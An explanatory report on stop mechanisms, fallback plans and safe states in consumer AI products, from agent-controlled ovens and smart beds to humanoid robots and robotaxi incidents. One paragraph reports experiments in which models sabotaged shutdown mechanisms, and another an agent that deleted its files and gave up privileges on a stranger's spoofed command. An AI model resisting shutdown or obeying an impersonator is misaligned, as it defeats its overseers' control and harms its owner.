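# Fallback plans and stop mechanisms in consumer AI products

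## What an AI product is made of and what it means to stop it

Consumer AI products are goods and services that the public uses directly and that rely on an AI model for some of what they do. They include chatbots, personal assistants that answer email or book travel, smart-home devices and driverless taxis. Any of them may become unable to continue, because a connection drops or a sensor fails, or may reach a point where continuing would hurt someone. A stop mechanism lets a person, the product itself or the company running it end or suspend what the product is doing. A fallback plan sets out in advance what takes over when the product stops, whether a simpler system, another model or a person.

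An AI product has several parts, which often belong to different companies. One part can stop while the others keep running, so a single switch may not stop the whole product.

### The parts, and what happens when one of them halts

The model is the trained software that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, usually text. It cannot heat an oven or send an email. *The Law of Stop* (Oren Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies have halted dangerous machines, points out that a model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more". Ordinary software called the agent program receives that request and acts on it, using the passwords and digital keys it holds for the user's accounts. The agent program is usually several programs, one that drives the model and others that connect it to tools such as a calendar, a browser or a household device.

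An AI system that carries out multi-step tasks in this way is an agent. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, identifies the ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

Some products also include a device with its own controller, which can run without the model. The company's servers store schedules, pass on commands and keep records. Some companies also employ remote staff who watch for alarms or help when a product gets stuck.

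Suppose a household assistant controls an oven. A user on a train types an instruction to heat the oven to 220 degrees and lower it to 160 after half an hour. The agent program passes the message to the model, the model outputs a request to set the oven to 220, and the agent program sends the command through the user's account with the oven's maker. The oven's controller then switches on the heat. The controller holds its last setting until a new one arrives, and the agent program prompts the model again after the half hour.

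| What halts | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New requests, including the one to turn the heat down | The oven, at 220 degrees |
| The agent program | All further steps of the task | The oven, at 220 degrees |
| The account with the oven's maker | Remote commands, including the user's own "off" | The oven, and any other errands in the task, such as messages to guests |
| The home internet connection | Remote commands | The oven and the agent program, each out of touch with the other |
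| The oven's power supply | The heat | The agent program, which may send the command again when the power returns |

Only the last of these halts makes the kitchen safer, and it leaves the software running. A stop control can also leave a hazard in place on machines without AI. Ooznest warns buyers of its WorkBee, a computer-controlled cutting machine, that the emergency stop halts the machine's movement but not the spinning router head that does the cutting.

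Perez finds the split between model and program reassuring. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it whatever the model outputs. These are out-of-band stops, which do not depend on the model reading and obeying a message. The argument holds for actions the program has yet to take, but less well for the oven, which already has its instruction. Perez acknowledges that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

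### The people involved

The user is the person who holds the account and gives the instructions. A bystander is someone who is not using the product but can be affected by it, such as a child in the kitchen or a cyclist beside a driverless taxi. The operator is the company that runs the product. It may have built the model itself, or it may rent the model from a developer and computers from a cloud provider. Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility for agents is spread across these companies and the open-source projects whose code they use, and conclude that no single one can ensure that an agent is reliable.

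These roles have very different powers. The user can usually cancel a task but cannot switch off the model for everyone. The operator can switch it off for everyone but is not in the kitchen to notice that the oven is smoking. The bystander may be standing next to the oven without knowing that an assistant controls it.

### Seven things that people call stopping

Everyday speech uses "stop" for acts with quite different results.

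Pausing a task suspends it so that it can continue later, while aborting cancels it but leaves the product on and able to take another. Agilent's *Emergency stops and pauses*, the instructions for a laboratory robot, distinguishes the two. When an operator pauses a run, the robot finishes the step in progress and waits for the operator to continue or abort. A separate red button halts the robot's head at once, but even after this emergency stop the robot can, in most cases, resume where it left off. A designer therefore has to decide both how suddenly a machine stops and whether stopping ends the task.

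Degrading means losing some functions while keeping others. An oven assistant whose camera fails might no longer judge whether the bread is brown but still keep time. Engineers call this graceful degradation if the designers planned the order in which functions stop.

When a product falls back, something else takes over its work. In guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft suggests setting a threshold beyond which failure becomes more likely or more serious, and switching at that point to another automated method or to a human. The automated method can be an older technology or a simpler version of the same model, and users may not notice the change if the results are similar. Handing over to a person, unlike switching to an automated method, requires someone who is paying attention, understands what the product was in the middle of doing, and is present to act, since a user on a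 train cannot open the oven door when an assistant hands over control of the oven.

Shutting down a product ends everything it does, including working functions that someone may have needed, such as the timer. Withdrawing a product goes further, because the operator takes it away from many or all users. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. A withdrawal can therefore be temporary, and the reason for it may have nothing to do with the people who lose the service.

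### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these ideas are older than AI. In a fail-safe design, a failure puts the machine in a safe state, where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm until someone deals with the problem. Chemical plants, Perez explains, commonly use designs in which losing power or a signal drives the process to that state, so a broken wire leads to a shutdown. Railways applied the same principle to communication. London's Metropolitan Railway protected stalled trains with detonators, small charges that a guard fixed to the rail and a passing wheel set off. Under its 1898 rule book, a driver who ran over one had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The oven that keeps heating when its connection drops follows the opposite rule, continuing unless it receives a signal to stop.

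The same vocabulary entered European AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in 2018. The group presented its guidelines in April 2019. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission's summary page, lists seven requirements. One is technical robustness and safety, which includes "a fall back plan in case something goes wrong". Fifteen months later, the group published the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist that organizations could use to examine their own systems.

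Two of its questions matter most here. In the section on human oversight, the group asked whether the organization had ensured "a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". In the section on reliability, it asked about "tested failsafe fallback plans to address AI system errors of whatever origin" and procedures for triggering them. Other questions on the list cover low-confidence results and whether a second system, AI-based or conventional, could keep things running after a fault.

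The wording is more careful than the phrase "stop button" suggests. It allows for a procedure instead of a button, applies to an operation and not necessarily the whole product, and requires the abort to be safe. The fallback question calls for tests, and an untested plan may well fail when it is needed. But "failsafe fallback" combines two properties, and a product can have one without the other. An oven that switches itself off when the model fails is fail-safe but has no fallback, since nothing finishes the cooking. If a second model takes over and makes the same mistake, the product has a fallback but is not fail-safe. The group's glossary does not clarify the terms, because it defines fault tolerance but neither "stop button" nor "fallback plan".

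The glossary distinguishes the end-user, for whom the product is meant, from a broader class of users that includes the technicians who maintain it. It calls people affected by a system "subjects" and gives the example of the general public under facial recognition, so the term covers bystanders. The stop-button question does not specify which of these people should be able to reach the button. The list was voluntary, but the EU's AI Act later made the ability to interrupt high-risk systems a legal requirement.

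### Perez's four questions

Perez objects to the language of buttons and kill switches. He thinks it makes stopping look like a mechanical choice between on and off, when a working stop also depends on rules about who may act and when. He proposes four questions to ask about any stop.

He begins with what he calls technical affordances: what can be stopped, at which point in the system, how quickly, and with what risk that the stop itself does damage. Interruption authority concerns who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection. The epistemic trigger is the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing, the least familiar of the four, concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or dispute a stop.

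The last two need separating because a trigger can be present when the only witness has no standing to act on it. In one of his own scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. The child can see the smoke, but the system gives the child no way to respond, and an operator's dashboard may show the oven at its requested temperature.

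This scenario also limits Perez's complaint about buttons. By his own account, part of the problem is that the oven has no mechanical stop that anyone present could use. For a household appliance, a plain switch within reach largely settles who has the authority to stop it, because the switch works for whoever presses it. His objection is stronger for products that have no single place to put a switch.

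### Four type cases

Perez uses the four questions to compare an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI. One product can combine these types. For example, a knob on the oven would resemble the escalator's stop button, while the assistant that sends the oven commands belongs with agentic AI.

The hazard on an escalator is easy to see, and anyone may press the red stop button without special knowledge, yet people still fail to press it. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a stop control does little for people who do not think to use it. Needless emergency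 stops are also dangerous because they can throw riders off their feet.

A process plant, such as a refinery, holds material that is hot, under pressure or reacting, so cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and automatic systems act when a measurement crosses a threshold engineers set in advance. The worker who notices the danger may not have the authority to act on it. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order.

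Railways add a coordination problem, because stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. On modern trains, pulling a passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them that. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

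Agentic AI combines the earlier difficulties. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the provider of the computers can each halt only part of the system. The firm that would lose by stopping holds most of the evidence that could justify a stop. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike an escalator or a train, may act to defeat the stop. He cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, though he acknowledges that the set-ups were artificial. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks, the rate of misbehavior linked to resisting shutdown was about 16 percent, among the lowest for any motive tested.

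A consumer product can also fail in the opposite way, by immediately obeying a stop from someone who has no right to give it, and this deserves as much attention. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

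## Safe states: the condition a product should be in after it stops

The agent that obeyed a stranger caused the damage by stopping. A stop helps only if it leaves the product in a safe state, where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm until someone deals with the problem.

The word "remain" excludes a condition that is harmless only for a moment, such as a robot balanced on one leg. "Unacceptable" allows for some harm, since a family that cannot use its oven for an evening is worse off, but less so than after a fire. The last clause sets a time limit, which depends on who is around to help. A house can go without heating for an hour in January, but not for two weeks while its owners are abroad. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such requirements rarely define one, so designers have to work it out for each product.

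### Fail-safe, fail-operational, fail-secure and switched off

"Switched off" describes the power supply and nothing else. An electric hob can be off and still burn a hand.

Many gas hobs are fail-safe. The flame heats a sensor that generates a small current, and the current holds the gas valve open against a spring. If the flame blows out, the current fades and the spring shuts the valve, without anyone having to act.

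A fail-operational product keeps performing its essential function after a failure, because stopping at once would be dangerous. For example, a mains-powered smoke alarm with a backup battery keeps working when the power goes out. The manufacturer has to pay for a second way of doing the same job, so designers usually reserve this approach for functions that people cannot safely lose, such as steering in traffic.

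The term "fail-secure" comes from the lock trade, where it describes a lock that stays locked when its power fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks instead. "Safe" refers to people who need to get out, and "secure" to people and property that need protection from an intruder.

Many battery-powered home locks use a motor to turn the bolt, so they neither lock nor unlock when the battery dies. The bolt stays where it was. The oven in the earlier example also held its last setting when the connection dropped. Holding the last position is sometimes the right choice, but a product may also do this when nobody has chosen a safe state for it.

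### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The same distinctions apply to kitchen appliances, although the standard does not cover them.

In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. One example is a blender that cuts the current when someone lifts the lid. The blades still spin for a moment, and larger machines in factories also keep moving after the power is cut. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, warns people to keep out of a machine's working area while it coasts to rest.

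In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off, according to *Stop Categories* by Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms. A washing machine might use its motor to brake a spinning drum, then cut power to the motor and unlock the door. Cutting the power first would make the drum take longer to stop, because the motor needs electricity to brake.

After a category 2 stop, the power stays on. A kitchen robot that stops while holding a full pot may need its motors to keep the pot level. Universal Robots says the arm also keeps to its planned path while it slows down, which matters when a swerve would spill the contents.

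The category numbers do not rank the stops by safety. Schneider Electric tells designers to choose among them based on a risk assessment and what the machine has to do. However, *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, permits only categories 0 and 1 for shutting down a machine in a dangerous situation and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so a fault or a stray command could make it move again.

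### Testing the argument that stopping is safe

The argument for switching a product off is that harm comes from what the product does, so it is safe once it stops doing anything. This is nearly right for a blender, which may explain the argument's appeal.

A product can cause harm by stopping. If an AI thermostat develops a fault during a hard frost and turns the boiler off, pipes freeze and burst, and a frail resident may become dangerously cold. A chatbot that goes silent on a user in crisis can also do harm. For most thermostat faults, a better safe state is a simple mechanical or electronic control that keeps the house at a fixed low temperature. But the safe state depends on the fault as well as the season. If the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, it has to go off whatever the weather, and someone must find the residents another source of warmth.

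A smart lock raises a harder problem because two emergencies call for opposite responses. A lock that stays locked when it fails can trap people inside during a fire, while one that unlocks lets in a burglar, who can trigger the failure by cutting the power. In both cases the danger comes from the emergency rather than from anything the lock does, and a lock that has just failed shouldn't be relied on to identify which emergency is happening.

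The usual solution is a mechanical handle on the inside that always draws back the bolt, while the outside stays locked. This lets people out without letting anyone in, so the lock does not have to identify the emergency. The handle does not help a small child who cannot turn it, or a neighbor trying to get in to rescue the child, so the household still needs a key or another way in that works without power.

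The boiler and the lock fit the claim that a stopped product does nothing. Other products do not, because only part of the product has stopped or because gravity and stored heat still act on it.

### The beds that stayed hot

Eight Sleep's Pod is a mattress system that heats or cools the bed and can be paired with a motorized base that raises the sleeper. The Pod relies on a cloud algorithm to regulate the temperature, according to *Incident 1243* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

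Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a timing error between two copies of a program that updates internet addresses. One copy applied an old set of addresses, and the other then deleted that set as out of date. This left the address entry for a widely used database blank, so systems that needed the database could not connect to it. The disruption continued in stages for about fourteen and a half hours.

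404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* describes some beds with the heat at full and others stuck in a sitting position. One woman had to unplug hers. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted an owner who wrote that their girlfriend's side had "set itself to 110 f", about 43 °C, and would not turn down. These are owners' complaints, not measurements, and they leave the mechanism unclear. The AI Incident Database describes beds stuck at their previous settings, but a bed that set itself to 110 degrees must have changed its setting. In both accounts, the heater kept running when its owner could no longer control it.

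Within days, Eight Sleep began releasing a fix. Its *Making the Pod outage-proof* explains that the new Backup Mode lets the phone app control the bed directly over Bluetooth. Owners can turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature, flatten the base and silence an alarm. Automatic adjustment stops because, without the cloud, the system cannot detect sleep phases reliably enough to make changes safely. When a product loses the data it needs to act on its own, it should leave the decisions to its user.

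However, these controls require someone who is awake and has a phone. Eight Sleep lists no automatic return to a neutral temperature, so the bed may stay at its last setting if the person sleeps through an outage. Backup Mode starts automatically after five minutes without Wi-Fi, but the company's incident team has to enable it during a cloud outage.

A gradual return to a mild temperature would probably be a better safe state for the bed's heater. But automatically lowering the base could hurt someone who sleeps upright because of breathing trouble, or crush a pet underneath. The bed may therefore need separate safe states for heat and position.

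### Robots that need power to stand

A two-legged robot is a more direct exception to the claim that a stopped product does nothing, because its motors constantly correct its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a walking humanoid will fall if its power is cut, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A vendor wrote the article, but the physics is not controversial.

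The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. The proposal was open for comment in Britain in early 2025, according to a notice from MTA, a manufacturing trade body. By mid-2026 it was a committee draft, still under review. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which may have legs or wheels.

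The draft was written specifically for robots that must balance, but it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover a two-legged robot built for a home kitchen. For robots in homes and other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A revision of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial use and had reached the final approval phase by mid-2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards had not kept pace with the technology, even though most of the research concerned physical safety.

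In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoids work in warehouses and factories, presented Digit 5, a robot that monitors its surroundings for people and can move aside, stop or sit down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, joked that the robot cowers before humans. Sitting is a good safe state for a humanoid because a seated robot has little distance left to fall if it loses power.

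Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the new version does not, but adds that legged robots remain less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. Agility describes what the robot should do but not how often it succeeds. To sit down, the robot needs time, working motors and a working controller, and it may have none of these if its controller fails in mid-stride. The robot's battery lasts 90 minutes, so it also has to sit or reach a charger before the charge runs out.

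### Why a process plant shuts down in sequence

Sitting down before cutting the power is a short shutdown sequence, but process plants need longer ones. In some reactors, the ingredients give off heat as they combine, and pumped water carries the heat away. If someone cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat, and the pressure rises until the vessel vents or bursts.

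Operators of such a reactor would typically stop the supply of ingredients first and keep the cooling running until the reaction died down. They would then lower the pressure, and only after that stop the pumps. Similarly, a cook using a pressure cooker has to turn off the heat and let the pressure fall before opening the lid. Perez points out that when a US federal court halts a dangerous workplace operation, its order must allow a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner".

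Such plants commonly use fail-safe designs, in which a loss of power drives the process to safety. This works only because engineers have arranged for the loss of power to set off the right movements. Electricity or compressed air holds each valve in its running position against a spring. When the supply fails, the springs close the valve that feeds the reactor and open the one that admits cooling water. The energy for these movements is already stored in the springs, so they don't depend on the failed supply. If cooling also needs a pump, the pump must have its own backup supply.

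Perez notes that the industry's main standard does not require this arrangement. The automatic shutdown is also only one layer of protection. The operator's response to an alarm comes before it, and relief valves and physical containment come after it in case the shutdown fails.

Software can weaken the shutdown layer. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker cannot reprogram a spring, which is a good reason to make the last layer of protection in a household product mechanical where possible.

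A robot arm bolted to a counter can have a brake that, like the spring-loaded valve, works when the power fails. The brake clamps the joints, so the arm holds its position without electricity. A two-legged robot would fall over with its joints locked, so it has to stay fail-operational for the few seconds it needs to sit down before it can safely lose power.

### Choosing safe states for a robot with a hot pan

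Designers can work out safe states by listing the product's operating modes, asking what harm stopping in each would cause, and choosing the least harmful way to stop. They need to count both the harm done while the product is stopping and the harm that builds up until someone arrives. For example, dropping a pan does most of its harm immediately, while turning off a boiler does almost none at first but may do a great deal over a cold weekend.

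In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that industrial teams approve a robot's exit states in advance, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create new risks. The table applies this method to a hypothetical two-legged home robot carrying a hot pan from the hob to the dining table.

| Operating mode | Harm from cutting power at once | Stop to choose | Resulting condition |
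|---|---|---|---|
| Standing with empty hands | The robot falls, perhaps onto someone | Sit, then cut power (category 1) | Seated, motors off |
| Gripping the pan on a lit hob | The robot may pull the pan down as it falls, and the hob stays on | Turn off the hob, release the pan, step back and sit, then cut power (category 1) | Pan on the hob, robot seated |
| Carrying the pan along a clear path | The robot falls and spills the hot food | Put the pan on a nearby heatproof surface and sit, then cut power (category 1) | Pan out of reach of children, robot seated |
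| Carrying the pan when a child runs in front | The robot and the pan may land on the child | Stand still and hold the pan level with the motors on (category 2) | A temporary halt until the robot can put the pan down |
| Standing with a person's finger caught in the gripper | The robot falls, and the gripper may stay shut | Open the gripper while the legs keep their power, then sit | Hand free, robot seated |
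| Carrying the pan when the balance controller fails | The robot falls and spills the hot food | A second controller takes over and the robot puts the pan down | Safe only if the robot has a second controller |

A robot that stops should sit if its hands are empty, but not if it is holding a hot pan, because sitting would lower the pan to a child's height. A "sit when in doubt" rule would therefore make some situations worse.

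The encounter with the child conflicts with wenglor's rule against using category 2 in danger. The rule is sound because a robot with live motors could start walking again. But cutting the power would make the robot drop the pan, and putting the pan down may require reaching across the child. Standing still is the best immediate response, but the robot cannot stay that way indefinitely, so the designer should treat it as a brief stage before a safe state.

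If the balance controller fails and the robot has no second one, no stop in the table works. The danger has to be addressed beforehand, either in the design or by not lifting the pan at all. A wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove most of the danger of a fall. The robot should also refuse the task unless its battery has enough charge for it to carry the pan, put it down and sit.

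A user may also say "stop" because dinner plans have changed. Gill-Lakhowal separates this withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. The robot is working properly but no longer has permission to continue to the table. The designer has to grant permission in advance for the few movements it still needs to put the pan down. An emergency-stop button would likewise need to start the right sequence for whatever the robot is doing.

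To check the plan, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exits, because a robot that stops well between tasks may still fail with one foot in the air and the pan halfway off the hob. Teams should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors, and they can use cold water in the pan for the first tests.

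## Driverless taxis: where stopping is itself a hazard

A driverless taxi that has to stop on a busy road may have nowhere safe to do so, unlike a home robot, which can usually put down what it is holding and stay still. If the taxi stops in the middle lane, it can endanger its passengers and hold up the traffic behind it. Taxi companies also run the same software in hundreds or thousands of cars, so a single cause can stop many of them at once.

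### The minimal risk condition

For an automated vehicle, the nearest thing to a safe state is the minimal risk condition. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the standard ISO 23793, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The car reaches it through a minimal risk maneuver, which begins when, for example, a component fails or the car is about to leave its intended operating conditions.

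The maneuver is meant to bring the car to the safest stop it can achieve, which is often not the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule to do this, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the maneuver begins, the car cannot return to normal driving automatically.

ISO sorts these maneuvers by how much the car has to do. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes while going straight, so it could leave its lane on a bend. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. Both leave the car standing in traffic. In a road shoulder stop (type 3), it leaves traffic and stops at the edge of the road. The 2024 document sets requirements and tests only for types 1 and 2. A second part of *Intelligent transport systems*, which ISO registered as a new project in August 2024, is meant to cover the shoulder stop.

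The standard does not specify when a car should begin the maneuver, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. The definition also counts only the risk of a crash. A car can therefore satisfy it while blocking an ambulance, which may well be an unacceptable harm.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term "minimal risk condition" is too strong, since the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. SAE International, the engineering society that shares the definition with ISO, now also uses the more modest "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission to UN talks on vehicle rules, notes that the proposed text requires no report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe place.

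### Whether a live lane can count

In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specializes in automated driving, asked whether a car stopped in an active traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition. He answered by splitting the term in two.

The attainable condition is the best state this particular car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected condition is the best state that a competent driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road. Smith gives three examples.

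| What happens | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stopped in the lane | Stopped on the shoulder |

In the deer strike, stopping in the lane is the best the car can do, but its driving system has still failed. A human driver blinded in the same collision would also stop there, but Smith points out that nobody can redesign a human, while a manufacturer can design a car to cope with losing sensors.

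Smith needs the distinction to avoid a circular definition. At level 3 of SAE's scale for driving automation, a person must take over when prompted, while at level 4 the system must reach the minimal risk condition without help. If that condition means whatever the system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and so qualifies as level 4, which leaves no systems at level 3. Smith therefore proposes a minimum requirement that the car stop outside an active lane unless the vehicle or the road prevents it.

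He admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. Getting out of the lane also poses a practical difficulty, because it requires more driving by a system that may already have misunderstood its surroundings.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when she stopped in traffic. A car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of an empty car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

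The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but a wheel was slipping against her legs, and the software stopped the car in response.

Cruise said the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it initiated a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it had no need to move.

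The engineers Cruise hired identified no hardware or software failure. One of the car's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. Koopman describes the problem as a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. A fallback that starts only when a component breaks would not have helped.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged the company to have its cars clear the road quickly. This is conjecture, but any company publicly blamed for blocking streets has the same incentive.

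Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise said a car with the new software would have remained stationary. California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's motor vehicle department believed the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later went out of business.

The crash complicates Smith's minimum standard because the car was trying to leave the traffic lane, as he recommends. His definition can cover the case, since a person under the car is a constraint imposed by the surroundings, but the car can act on that constraint only if it detects her. After any contact with a person or an unidentified object, staying put is the better default, even in a lane with moving traffic.

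### The San Francisco blackout

Two years later, driverless taxis caused trouble by staying put. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for their answer.

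Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived in a spike, and the staff could not keep up. According to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities commission (2026), requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, or about twice per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, had incorrectly written that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. After more than 96 percent of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

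Waymo objects that the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the problem with dark traffic signals. But the company treats the location and duration of individual stoppages as confidential, so the city cannot check how many blocked a junction, or for how long.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a stationary Waymo. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and were still asking at 5:55 when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the filing does not give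 the patient's outcome.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. One of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. These waits delayed the people who knew which car was blocking an ambulance. Waymo later said the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the replies to the cars.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips but does not move cars already stopped in a junction. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have acted as soon as its cars began having trouble, and called the episode an "operational management failure". SFMTA is more cautious about blame because it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records.

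Most of the waiting cars were probably not in a minimal risk condition as ISO defines it. They could resume driving once somebody answered, so their wait counts as a temporary stop, not a minimal risk maneuver. Rules about where a maneuver should end don't apply to such a stop, even if it lasts half an hour. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

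### How a queue overwhelms remote staff

A simple calculation shows why a well-staffed company can fall behind so quickly. The figures are illustrative and do not describe Waymo.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 40 remote staff on duty. On a normal evening, each car sends one request an hour, and each request takes one staff member a minute to handle. About 17 requests arrive each minute, so about 17 staff are busy at any time, and the company seems to have more than twice the staff it needs.

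Then the traffic lights fail, and each car sends a request every five minutes. The 40 people can answer only 40 of the 200 requests that arrive each minute, so about 160 cars are waiting after the first minute.

The queue eventually levels off because waiting cars send no further requests. This happens when the cars still driving send 40 requests a minute. At one request per five minutes of driving, that takes 200 cars. Staff are helping another 40, so the remaining 760 of the 1,000 cars are in the queue. At 40 answers a minute, each waits 19 minutes for one minute of help. After only ten minutes, about 700 cars are already standing still.

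The company planned its staffing on the assumption that cars run into trouble independently, but in a blackout they all have the same problem at once. To handle that with staff alone, the company would need several times as many people, most of them idle on an ordinary evening. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. In this example, 40 people can keep up as long as each car needs help no more than about once every 25 minutes.

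Waymo chose this remedy. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, when its fleet was smaller. It has since built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests. It has also built an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Both should help in the next blackout, but they would help less in an emergency that disrupted the cars for some other reason, such as debris on the roads after an earthquake.

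As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in the example. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Seven companies replied to a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often their cars need it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

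Real queues are also more complicated than the calculation. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in order might not free any cars until the one blocking them moved. Most remote staff also can't drive a car out of the way. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's agents give advice, and that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Smith adds that the cars would have had no remote help if the mobile network had failed along with the power.

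### The cars that froze in Wuhan

In San Francisco, most of the cars could continue driving once they had an answer. On March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars stopped. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" but gave no further explanation at the time, and the cause was still under investigation.

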